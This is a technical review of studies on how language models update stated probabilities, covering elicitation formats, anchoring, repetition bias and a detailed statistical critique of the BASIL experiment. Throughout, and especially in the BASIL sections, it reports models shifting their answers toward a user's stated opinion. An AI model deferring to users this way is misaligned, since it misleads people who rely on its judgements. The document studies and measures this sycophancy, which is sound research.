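In Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on the likelihoods only through their ratio, so it stays the same if a piece of evidence becomes ten times rarer both when the claim is true and when it is false. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity and argue that it amounts to complete trust. A text message asking for money is more suspicious from an acquaintance than from a relative, partly because acquaintances rarely ask.

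They prove that a reader who lacks this property, but meets their other conditions for Bayesian updating, behaves as if applying Bayes' rule to adjusted likelihoods:

adjusted likelihood = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood.

Here τ is the reader's trust, and the alternative likelihood comes from the reader's own theory of how the evidence might have arisen. If the evidence is equally probable under that theory whether or not the claim is true, the reader always under-updates.

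The used-car example fits this account. Suppose the model has a trust of 0.625 and otherwise assumes that the transcript would contain the buyer's question half the time, whether or not there is a deal. The likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.10 become 0.56 and 0.25, and their ratio falls from 6 to 2.25. The posterior is then exactly 0.60, the answer that looked like under-updating. If this explanation is right, an agreeing user has no under-updating to correct, and any push from an uninformed user makes the answer worse.

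Rarer evidence would distinguish the two explanations. If the likelihoods were 0.06 and 0.01, a model that always moves 45 percent of the way would still answer 0.60, while the distrustful one would answer 0.44. The coherence study's results hint at distrust, since its base models moved a smaller fraction of the way when the evidence was less probable. But the likelihoods of improbable phrases may be noisier, which would also flatten the slope.

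A prompt can rule out distrust of the evidence by stipulating how the evidence arose and how likely each result was, as the protein problems do. If the model supplies the likelihoods in the car example, the researcher should ask how probable it is that the transcript would show the buyer asking about pick-up, not how probable it is that a buyer would ask. The first question already allows for a faulty or invented transcript, so the benchmark includes that doubt and the model has no reason to discount the evidence again.

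Models may not distrust a source appropriately even when they have reason to. Li and colleagues also gave models a forecast and the source's past accuracy. An ideal reader would discount the forecast from the start and drop it once new tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they ran locally, only Qwen3 32B did both.

Over-updating is also harder to explain by distrust. A reader might suspect that the evidence is stronger than stated, but Noor and Yang prove that no single alternative theory makes a reader over-react to rare evidence in every case.

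### The models of 2026

For the strongest recent models, these studies show little sign of a general tendency to under-update. In the coin test, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the written-out tosses a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out tosses, a bias towards new evidence. Li and colleagues could see only these three models' replies, so they could not tell how much hidden reasoning had contributed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* found that large models' beliefs about historical criminal trials correlated moderately with estimated Bayesian posteriors, but a correlation does not show how large the updates were.

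The buyer's question in the car example is more like the biology task than the coin test, because the model has to judge the likelihoods itself. Both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol over-reacted on the biology task. If they did the same with the buyer's question, an agreeing user would push them further from the benchmark. Under-updating remains plausible for models that answer without reasoning and in long conversations. In other cases, a researcher would need to measure under-updating for the particular model and task before concluding that a user's agreement corrects it.

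## How anchoring and the way of asking distort stated probabilities

To measure an update, a researcher needs two probabilities from a model, one before the evidence and one after. The method used to get them, called elicitation, can shrink the apparent update by more than half. Numbers and answers elsewhere in the prompt can also pull the model's reply towards them. Some apparent under-updating or deference may therefore come from the measurement.

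### Five ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number, but models tend to give the same few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 percent of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68 percent of questions and got 79 percent of those right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and got 85 percent of those questions right.

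A model that rounds this way can't report a small update. The step from 90 to 95 raises the log odds by 0.75, slightly more than the 0.69 that the user's remark added in the car example. A trivial change in the prompt can therefore look like strong deference when the model is near a rounding boundary, and real evidence can seem to have no effect when it is far from one. A model that has already answered 100 can't raise its answer in response to further support.

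Researchers can ask for a frequency instead. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models about their own behaviour in the form "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take a certain action. For a belief, the question might be how many times out of ten the model would say yes. The model still writes a number, so its answers may cluster on the same favoured values. The answer also predicts what the model would say, which is different from the probability it assigns to the belief. A model that gives a deal a probability of 0.60 and always gives the likelier answer would say yes ten times out of ten.

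Repeated sampling takes two forms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for a probability five times in separate contexts and averages the numbers. This smooths out random variation, but a model that always writes 95 will still average 95. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes a method that asks for a single answer five times and counts how often each answer appears. With five samples, the estimated probability can change only in steps of 0.2. If the model nearly always gives the likelier answer, the share choosing that answer jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the model's belief in it passes 0.5, so a small change in belief can look like a huge update.

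A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities directly if the developer allows it, which avoids the model's tendency to favour certain numbers when it states a probability. In one version of this method, called P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the word "true".

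Token probabilities depend heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models in several contexts. The average was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when the same answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. Most of the effect on their comparisons came from changing the instruction. A user's remark also changes the text before the answer, so some of its effect on a token probability may be unrelated to the user's opinion.

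The last method is to judge confidence from ordinary prose, which requires converting words to numbers. Without such a conversion, a researcher can't tell whether a change from "probable" to "likely" is an update or a change of style. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests the conversion by having models assign a number to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and comparing the numbers with human norms.

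### How well the methods agree

Early results on stated confidence conflicted. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities derived from their outputs. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, and that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to accuracy.

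More recent work doesn't show that one method is consistently better either. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open chat models for their confidence in every option of multiple-choice questions. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for a verbal scale and 0.61 for a stated percentage. This points the opposite way from Tian's result. Kim and Kang offer a reason for such disagreements. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, the context in which they read the token probability determined whether it or the stated number looked better calibrated.

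Stated confidence is usually too high, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found average confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent, but the models were underconfident on the easiest tests. All 12 models in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) were overconfident on hard tasks, by 20 to 63 percentage points.

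One test by Michael and colleagues shows how this pattern resembles under-updating. The model guesses how long a person of a given age and sex will live, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, but the correct figure was under 10 percent. As the questions became harder, chat models' overconfidence grew by about 0.73 points for each point that the correct probability fell, so their confidence fell only about a quarter as much as it should have. Reasoning models did much better, with confidence falling roughly five sixths as much as it should have.

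A stronger model's stated confidence isn't always a reliable sign that its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the unusual task of identifying an author's age from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

A model's answers can still be consistent across different kinds of question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. For highly capable models, a single inferred belief per case predicted the other replies well, ordering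 pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of this belief.

Weaker models' replies sometimes reflected a shared belief but used inconsistent numerical scales. This is a serious problem for measuring c and s because both are distances on the scale. Two elicitation methods can rank claims in the same order of probability and still give different values for how far the model moved. Atwell and colleagues addressed this by running their experiment with three elicitation methods.

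### When the format shrinks the update

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much the answer format alone matters. Each item has an image caption, a claim about the scene, a sentence that makes the claim more likely and one that makes it less likely. The models gave their probabilities in separate calls, either as one number or as five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged.

Qwen3 8B moved an average of 18.6 percentage points in the expected direction with one number and 10.7 with five estimates, a drop of 43 percent. For OLMo 2 7B, another small model, the average update fell 68 percent, from 20.0 points to 6.3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, it fell only from 25.3 to 22.8.

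Averaging explains some of this, because it pulls scattered estimates towards the middle. When Jhang used only the estimate with the most weight, Qwen3's update recovered to about 14 points, but OLMo's stayed near 5.5. The one-number format also hid a good deal of confusion. In that format, OLMo's reply didn't change for 29 percent of the sentences. With five estimates, that share fell to about 1 percent, but the share of moves in the wrong direction rose from about 17 percent to 40 percent.

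These items have no correct answer for how far a probability should move, so the results can't show which format is closer to the truth. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a later experiment that can. Models were told that an outcome had happened and then estimated its probability, so the correct answer was 100 percent. gpt-oss-120b fell short of that by 10.7 points more when asked for five estimates than when asked for one. The model and the evidence were the same, so the format caused the additional under-updating. Claude Sonnet 5.5's shortfall was 4.2 points smaller with five estimates than with one.

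### Anchors that imitate both biases

Anchoring can produce the same numbers as either bias. Suppose the model in the car example works out the correct probability, 0.80, but its earlier answer of 0.40 is still in the conversation and pulls the new answer toward it. If the stated answer is 45 percent of the way from the earlier number to the correct one in log odds, it is 0.60. In general, a weight of w on the earlier number gives c = 1 − w, so a single before-and-after comparison isn't enough to distinguish anchoring from a failure to weigh the evidence.

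Anchoring on a number the user mentions can also look like deference. If the user mentions 90 percent, a model that starts at 0.60 and moves 39 percent of the way to 0.90 in log-odds will answer 0.75, the same answer that looked deferential.

Asking for the prior and posterior in separate chats, as Jhang did in the image-caption study, removes the first problem. But Filbry and colleagues found that separate chats can make a model's probabilities less coherent. Leaving the earlier reply in view also affects the model's confidence, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

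Researchers typically test anchoring by asking whether a quantity is above or below an arbitrary number, the anchor, and then asking for an estimate. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), most of the models tested scored in that range or higher, though larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible.

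Jhang's multi-estimate study used 50 factual questions, with anchors set at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed each anchor to either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. With random anchors and a single estimate, Qwen3 8B had an anchoring index of 0.946, meaning its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. Asking for five estimates cut the index to 0.338 and the difference to about 32 percent. In gpt-oss-120b, asking for five estimates instead raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197 and the difference from about 3 percent to 17 percent. Jhang reports these figures as descriptive, not as confirmed effects. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring on random numbers.

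Models seem to anchor much more on quantities they don't know. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of exactly zero on known facts, but anchored almost totally on invented quantities such as the properties of fictional commodities. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available. Confidence may matter more than knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when they are accurate but unconfident. A user's number is therefore likely to have the most influence on the uncertain claims that researchers use to study updating.

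Little of this influence appears to be social. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) embedded numbers from 0 to 10 in 700 images and found that they explained between 18 and 77 percent of the variation in the scores six models gave the images. Of four wordings tested on three of the models, the one that appealed to other people's judgement generally had the weakest effect, when it should have been among the strongest if the models had been deferring. In simulated price negotiations, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found no significant correlation between a buyer's assigned personality, including its agreeableness, and its susceptibility to the seller's anchor.

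In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two everyday options was better for a person. Labeling a randomly chosen option as the status quo or the default often had only a small effect. The opinion of an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had a large effect. The models gave more weight to an informed opinion than to a random label, as sensible deference requires. But the experiment had no uninformed adviser, so it can't show whether the models would defer to one as well.

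### One remedy, several biases

Jhang's results suggest that a single change of format won't fix both under-updating and anchoring, as it might if they came from the same weakness. One task involved base rates, which people tend to neglect. For example, if 10 percent of people have a condition and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also flags 10 percent of healthy people, a positive result means a 50 percent chance of having the condition. When the numbers were stated clearly and the models gave one estimate, they were nearly exact. Asking for five estimates increased the error by about 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3 8B.

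A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, compared four ways of asking. The framing problems present the same facts either as success rates or as failure rates, which should not change the answer. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Way of asking | Bayesian problems | Framing problems |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one number | 0.8 | 0.0 |
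| Five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Five weighted estimates | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Using five weighted estimates doubled the Bayesian error but cut the framing error by almost three quarters, although most of that reduction came from Gemma. Writing out the arithmetic nearly eliminated both errors, but these problems included every number the models needed.

Changing the scale also had mixed effects. Dai and Wang found that confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than on the usual 0 to 100. In Jhang's study, replacing a 0 to 100 scale with 0 to 13 reduced the share of replies that repeated a percentage in the prompt from 31 percent to 1 percent. But the models' answers were further from the correct probabilities, with Bayesian error rising by 6.8 points.

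Warnings about bias have similar limits. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prompts meant to counter bias greatly reduced three older models' preference for the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on tests of a family of judgement biases that includes anchoring and base-rate neglect.

### Repetition bias

A user who says "I think the answer is B" expresses an opinion and also adds another "B" to the prompt. Models may choose an option more often simply because the prompt names it more often, which *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) calls repetition bias.

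The test used Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, on multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy was 75 percent when the user gave no opinion and 41 percent when the user favoured a wrong answer. The usual method would count the whole 34-point drop as sycophancy.

To find out how much of the drop in accuracy came from the extra words, andrejfsantos left the user's sentence unfinished, so that it named no answer. Accuracy fell by only about 1 point. The next control named an answer in an irrelevant context, such as a shop called "Answer A". Accuracy was then 56 percent, compared with 68 percent when the shop's name was a meaningless placeholder. Repeating an answer's name therefore accounted for about 12 points of the drop, which leaves about 22 for sycophancy.

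This subtraction assumes that the effects are additive and that a name influences the model as much in an odd story about a shop as in a user's opinion, but neither assumption is certain. The size of the effect is also unlikely to carry over to every model and task. In a conformity experiment by Bose, five scripted participants in turn gave the same wrong answer to an easy perceptual question. When the prompt did not identify the experiment, three newer models conformed in fewer than 1 percent of trials, despite the repetition.

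### Controls for either bias

Before attributing a small update to a model's reasoning, a researcher should ask for the prior and posterior in separate chats, with the same instructions and scale. Repeating the prior question without new evidence shows how much the answers vary by chance. Priors should be well away from 0 and 1, and at least some items need a known correct posterior, including a few where the evidence is conclusive. The researcher should also check whether the update is still too small with a second elicitation method. If it is too small only when the model gives five estimates, the format is more likely to be the cause than the reasoning.

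Tests of deference need controls for the wording of the user's remark. In the car example, the model outputs 0.60 when the user expresses no view. Each sentence below would go into a fresh copy of the prompt.

| Added sentence | What a change from 0.60 could mean |
|---|---|
| "I can't tell whether there will be a deal." | An effect of the extra words or of naming the outcome |
| "This transcript is number 90 in the file." | Anchoring on an irrelevant number, or an effect of the extra words |
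| "I believe there will be a deal." | Deference, or either effect in the first row |
| "I believe there will be a deal. This transcript is number 12 in the file." | Deference if the reply rises, anchoring if it falls |

The difference between the third reply and the first is a better estimate of deference than the difference between the third reply and 0.60. The prompt must also make clear that the user has read only this transcript, so that the user's opinion adds no evidence.

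## An experiment in which the user's opinion reduced the model's error

*BASIL* provides the most direct evidence that deference can correct under-updating. Atwell and colleagues measured how a user's opinion changed both a model's answer and its error. A user who believed the claim usually brought the model's answer closer to the Bayesian benchmark when it started below the benchmark, but moved it further away when it started above. However, random noise could produce a similar pattern because of how the study appears to sort answers into these two groups.

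### The tasks, the questions and the benchmark

Atwell and colleagues chose three tasks that involve uncertainty. In the first, a model reads part of a conversation and estimates the probability of a particular ending, such as a personal attack in a discussion between Wikipedia editors or a deal in a negotiation. In the second, the model judges whether an action in a short story is moral. In the third, it judges whether an action is socially acceptable, at first without knowing the country. The sample contained 500 conversations for the first task and 500 scenarios for the other two.

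Each item also needs a piece of evidence. For the first two tasks, GPT-5.1 wrote a one-sentence scenario that would make the outcome more likely. Some of its early attempts mentioned the outcome, which would have made the posterior 100 percent by definition, so the researchers told it to leave the outcome out. For the third task, the evidence is the name of the country. Two annotators checked whether the scenarios were coherent, plausible and supportive of the outcome. Both approved about 92 percent of the morality scenarios, but one approved only 80 percent of the conversation scenarios and the other 74 percent.

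The model then answers separate questions about its prior, its two likelihoods and its posterior. The first three answers give the benchmark:

benchmark = (prior × L₁) / (prior × L₁ + (1 − prior) × L₀),

where L₁ is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and L₀ is its probability if the claim is false. This is Bayes' rule from the car example, written in probabilities instead of odds.

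The benchmark tests coherence, not accuracy, and the models' priors were poor forecasts. When asked directly, the models had an average Brier score of 0.30. This score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always answering 0.50 would score 0.25.

The researchers ask the model for its posterior under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains the evidence but no one's opinion. In the second, it says that an unspecified third party believes the claim, and in the third, that the user does. The benchmark is the same in all three, so it gives the opinion no weight as evidence. The third-party condition is meant to compensate by showing how far the model moves for an opinion that isn't the user's, but it can't show how far the model should move. As *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context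 Updating?* points out, Bayes' rule could determine that only if one knew exactly how informative the source was.

Atwell and colleagues obtained the probabilities in three ways. They asked the model a direct question once with its output randomness turned off, asked the same question five times with randomness on, and asked a "hybrid" question about how many times out of ten it would say the claim is true.

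### One item with illustrative numbers

In the paper's version of the wedding example, Anna skips her friend Stacy's wedding because it is too far away. The evidence is that Anna supports three children and can't take more days off work. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to Anna's action being moral. It estimates that circumstances like hers would be present in 30 percent of cases where the action is moral and 10 percent of cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the Bayesian benchmark is 0.75. Given those circumstances, the model answers 0.60 with no opinion in the prompt, 0.65 when the prompt says a third party believes the action is moral, and 0.72 when it says the user does.

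The study's first measure is the shift in log odds. The third party's opinion raises the log odds by 0.21, and replacing the third party with the user raises them by another 0.33, for a total of 0.54. Atwell and colleagues treat the second increase as the effect specific to the user.

The second measure is the change in Bayesian error. The model misses the benchmark by 0.15 when the user gives no opinion and by 0.03 when the user gives one, so the error falls by 0.12.

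For a second item, the benchmark is 0.60 and the model answers 0.70 by itself. The same shift of 0.54 in log odds raises this answer to 0.80, so the error grows from 0.10 to 0.20. The study combines the two items using the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It rises from 0.127 to 0.143. This change is only 0.016, although the first item's error fell by 0.12 and the second's rose by 0.10.

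### Results for six models

The table gives results for direct questions, before any adjustment of the probabilities. The last three columns show how much the root mean square error changed when the prompt included the user's opinion. A minus sign means the error fell, and an asterisk marks a change that Atwell and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Model | Shift in log odds | Error change, first answer below benchmark | Error change, first answer above benchmark | Error change, all answers |
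|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161* | −0.200* | +0.072 | +0.059* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551* | −0.087* | +0.213* | +0.037* |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641* | −0.355* | +0.081* | −0.032 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294* | −0.168* | +0.068 | +0.016 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398* | −0.104* | +0.097* | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152* | −0.091* | +0.032* | +0.004 |

Every model moved towards the user. A shift of 0.398 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and one of 1.161 multiplies them by 3.2. The paper doesn't make clear whether these shifts are measured from the answer with no opinion or from the answer with a third party's opinion. If they are measured from the latter, the total shifts are larger.

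These changes in error are large. In an earlier version of the study, which reported results for four models, the average absolute error with direct questions and no opinion ranged from 0.16 for Phi-4 to 0.26 for Mistral.

Most of these changes cancel out in the last column. GPT-4o mini's error fell by 0.104 in one group and rose by 0.097 in the other, so its overall change was only −0.012. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the overall change was +0.004. Someone who saw only these overall figures might think the models' deference had no effect on their reasoning, when it had changed many individual answers for better or worse.

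Atwell and colleagues call the improvement a "compensatory distortion", meaning that social pressure moves a "stubborn" model "toward the rational posterior by accident". In their view, the user's opinion hides a weakness in how the model handles evidence and doesn't improve its reasoning.

The split was similar when the researchers sampled each answer five times. For all six models, the error fell in the first group and rose in the second, and every change was significant except Phi-4's fall. The hybrid question gave more erratic results. In the first group, the error rose by 0.095 for Llama 3.2 1B and fell by as much as 0.746 for Mistral. In the second group, the error changed by exactly 0.000 for three models, possibly because the group was empty, and rose for the other three, but not significantly. Atwell and colleagues concentrate on the other two methods because the models answered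 the hybrid question inconsistently.

The idea of a compensating error came partly from the earlier version's data. With direct questions, the user's opinion significantly reduced the error for only one model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.262 to 0.239. The researchers suggested that the model had under-updated and that sycophancy had corrected for this. But with the hybrid question, the same model's error rose significantly, from 0.216 to 0.241. A Northeastern University article about the earlier version said that models "overcorrect their beliefs" to suit the user, and didn't mention the possible correction. The revised version made the idea a formal hypothesis and tested it by sorting the answers.

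### How noise can imitate the result

In the text, Atwell and colleagues describe two conditions for including an answer in the comparison. The first is whether the model's answer without the user's opinion is below or above the benchmark. The second is whether sycophancy "occurs", meaning that the answer is higher with the user's opinion than without it.

If the study applied both conditions, half of the result was certain in advance, because an answer that is already too high and then rises must end up further from the benchmark. For answers that start too low, the hypothesis was that the error "may increase or decrease", so no result could have contradicted it. The consistent fall in error in this group is still a finding, but chance can also produce it.

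Suppose a model has no bias and ignores the user. Its first and second answers to each item differ from the benchmark by independent random amounts drawn from the same normal distribution, centered on zero. The table shows how the two conditions affect these answers, with errors in standard deviations.

| Items included | Share of all items | Error of first answer | Error of second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
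| First answer too low, second answer higher | 37.5% | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| First answer too high, second answer higher | 12.5% | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| All items | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The user appears to correct the low answers and worsen the high ones, even though the user has no effect. When the first answer is too low, the second condition discards every item whose second answer is even lower. This keeps disproportionately many very low first answers and removes many of the worst second answers. When the first answer is too high, the condition keeps the items whose first answer is only slightly high and whose second answer is even higher.

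The noise can occur even with random sampling turned off. A model then normally repeats its answer to an identical prompt, but a change of wording can still move the answer for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. Rounding to a few frequently used numbers adds more variation.

The effect also does not depend on the two errors being independent. They will often be correlated, because both answers to an item are compared with the same benchmark, which may be wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, the error still falls from 1.10 to 0.77 in the first group and rises from 0.77 to 1.35 in the second.

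A similar problem arises in research on people. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random noise, added to judgements that otherwise follow probability theory, can explain several familiar biases. One of its simulations adds random error to people's confidence in facts, such as whether Sweden's population is above a certain number, and measures how often they then judge two claims together more probable than one of them alone.

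### Did the study apply both conditions?

The most likely explanation for the published figures is that the two groups leave out items on which the answer fell or stayed the same. With the hybrid question, Llama 3.2 1B's error was unchanged in the group that started too high and rose by 0.095 in the group that started too low, yet its overall error fell by 0.199. If the two groups covered all the items, the overall error could not fall without falling in at least one of them. Similarly, with five samples, a fine-tuned version of the same model had error increases of 0.096 and 0.225 in the two groups but an overall decrease of 0.025. Averaging over tasks with groups of different sizes might also produce such figures, so this explanation isn't proven.

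The results for Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 1B with direct questions point the other way. Under both conditions, every answer that started too high would get worse, and such a consistent change should be easy to detect, yet the rises for these two models are not significant. The groups may have been very small (the paper does not give their sizes), or the statistical test may have been weak. Atwell and colleagues plan to release their code, which could settle the matter, but it doesn't seem to be public yet.

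Sorting only by the first answer would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the noise were unbiased, the error would stay the same in both groups. But if the answers were half a standard deviation too low on average, the error would fall from 1.23 to 1.12 in the low group and rise from 0.82 to 1.12 in the high group, even if the user had no effect. This is regression to the mean, in which unusual first answers tend to be followed by more typical second ones.

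Unbiased noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In the simulated results above, the rise in the high group is larger than the fall in the low group. In the real results, the fall is larger than the rise for five of the six models with direct questions, and for four of the six with five samples. A real shortfall in the models' answers would explain the difference. So might a large number of benchmarks of exactly 1, where any error makes the answer too low.

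To fix this, a researcher could ask for the posterior twice without an opinion, use the first reply only to assign each item to a group, and then compare the error of the second reply with the error when the user gives an opinion. Every item would stay in its group, including those on which the answer fell. If the answers differed only by noise, the error would be 1.00 in both groups, with or without the opinion.

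The prior and likelihoods also need to be measured twice, once to sort the items and once to score them. If the same replies are used for both, the low group will contain many items whose benchmark is too high by chance, and any upward push will seem to reduce the error.

With these precautions, a fall in the low group's error is real evidence that the user's opinion corrected a shortfall. If the model had no shortfall, a user who raised every answer by 0.4 standard deviations would increase the error from 1.00 to 1.08 in both groups. Atwell and colleagues already sampled each answer five times, so they could use some of those samples for sorting and the rest for measurement.

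### The wording of the evidence also changed

In the direct questions for the first two tasks, the prompt without an opinion begins "Suppose we know that the following happens" and then gives the evidence. In the user condition, the user replaces that sentence by saying they believe in the outcome "because the following happens". The evidence is now part of the user's argument, and the model is no longer instructed to treat it as a fact.

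A careful reader might answer the two prompts differently even without deferring to the user. Suppose the model in the wedding example assigns a 70 percent probability to the user's description of Anna's situation, and otherwise returns to its prior of 0.50. Its answer should then be 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.57. If it answers 0.72, the user's opinion has raised the answer by 0.15, not the 0.12 the study would record. The change of wording could also make the study overstate deference. The word "because" indicates that the evidence supports the outcome, so a model that had missed the connection might raise its answer in response to the argument.

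The third-party prompts use the same "because" wording, so this objection doesn't apply to the comparison between the third party and the user. Atwell and colleagues found that, overall, the user's belief moved the models significantly further than the third party's did.

The hybrid questions about conversations also avoid most of the problem, because they present the evidence as known and add the user's opinion in a separate sentence. The hybrid questions for the other two tasks use the same "because" wording as the direct ones, so the better wording appears in only one of the three tasks, and only with the method that produced the least consistent answers.

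### Users who agree with the evidence

In the conversation and morality tasks, GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence to support the outcome, and the user always believed in that outcome. The share of users who side with the evidence, q in the earlier formula, was therefore 1 by design, except in scenarios where the evidence didn't support the outcome as intended. This is the most favourable setting for a model whose deference and under-updating cancel out.

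The cultural task is different because the country can make an action either more or less acceptable. The user always says the action is acceptable because of the country, even when the country makes it less acceptable.

Atwell and colleagues call any answer above the benchmark "over-updating", which is right only if the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a model gives an action a 0.60 chance of being acceptable, and learning the country should reduce this to 0.20. If the model answers 0.40, it has updated too little, but the study would classify it as over-updating. A user who calls the action acceptable might then raise the answer to 0.55. Deference and under-updating both push the answer too high in this case, so the user makes the error larger. The group that started above the benchmark may include an unknown number of such items, so some of the harm in that group may come from under-updating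 with a mistaken user rather than from over-updating with a user who agrees with the evidence.

### Benchmarks of exactly 0 or 1

Across the experiments, 16.7 percent of the benchmarks were exactly 0 or 1. Another 6.3 percent were undefined because the model's answers implied that the evidence had zero probability, and Atwell and colleagues excluded these.

When the benchmark is 1, any lower answer counts as an under-update, so a push towards the claim reduces the error. The same push increases the error when the benchmark is 0, because any higher answer then counts as an over-update. Both kinds of item contribute to the pattern in the results, even if the model's update was sensible and one of its likelihoods was poorly estimated.

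The cultural task probably leads to such answers. The model estimates the probability that an action takes place in a particular country, first supposing that the action is acceptable and then that it isn't. With nearly 200 countries in the world, many sensible answers would be below 1 percent. If a model rounds 0.9 percent to 1 and 0.4 percent to 0, a likelihood ratio of 2.25 becomes infinite and the benchmark becomes 1. If it rounds both to 0, the benchmark is undefined.

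The problem was far worse in the experiment with infinite likelihood ratios in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, where GPT-4o's posterior was also at least 95 percent in 75 percent of cases, and Claude's in 89 percent.

*BASIL* adjusted the priors with known outcomes, which reduced the share of extreme benchmarks to 4.9 percent. The low group still improved for all six models with direct questions, by 0.082 for GPT-4o mini and 0.103 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So extreme benchmarks don't seem to explain the whole pattern, although the adjustment also changed the posteriors and didn't address the selection problem.

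### The results without sorting

The overall change in error uses all the items with a defined benchmark, so the selection effect can't produce it. It also has a simple interpretation. Suppose that the user's opinion raises the answers by d on average, and that the average error beforehand was m, which is negative if the answers were too low. If the spread of the errors stays the same, then

change in mean squared error = d² + 2dm.

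The error falls only if m is below −d/2, so the earlier rule that a push helps if it is less than twice the gap also holds for averages. Random noise adds the same amount to the error before and after the push, so it cancels out.

The table compares the overall change in root mean square error for the three ways of asking.

| Model | Direct question | Five samples | Hybrid question |
|---|---|---|---|
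| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.059* | +0.017* | −0.199* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.037* | +0.032* | +0.060* |
| Mistral 7B | −0.032 | −0.023 | −0.055* |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.016 | −0.022 | −0.087* |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.012 | −0.095* | −0.162* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.004 | 0.000* | −0.022* |

GPT-4o mini provides the strongest evidence of a compensating error. The user's opinion reduced its overall error with all three methods, and significantly with two. The reduction was largest with the hybrid question, though only its conversation prompts kept the evidence as a known fact. After the adjustment that removed most of the extreme benchmarks, the opinion still reduced the error by 0.057 with five samples and 0.212 with the hybrid question, but increased it by 0.004 with direct questions.

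The evidence from the other models is weaker or contrary. Llama 3.2 3B got worse with every method, even though most of its simulated users agreed with the evidence. Llama 3.2 1B improved only with the hybrid question, where its answers moved away from the user's opinion by 0.802 in log odds, so deference can't be the reason. Mistral's error fell with all three methods, but the drop was significant only with the hybrid question, where its reported shift in log odds was zero.

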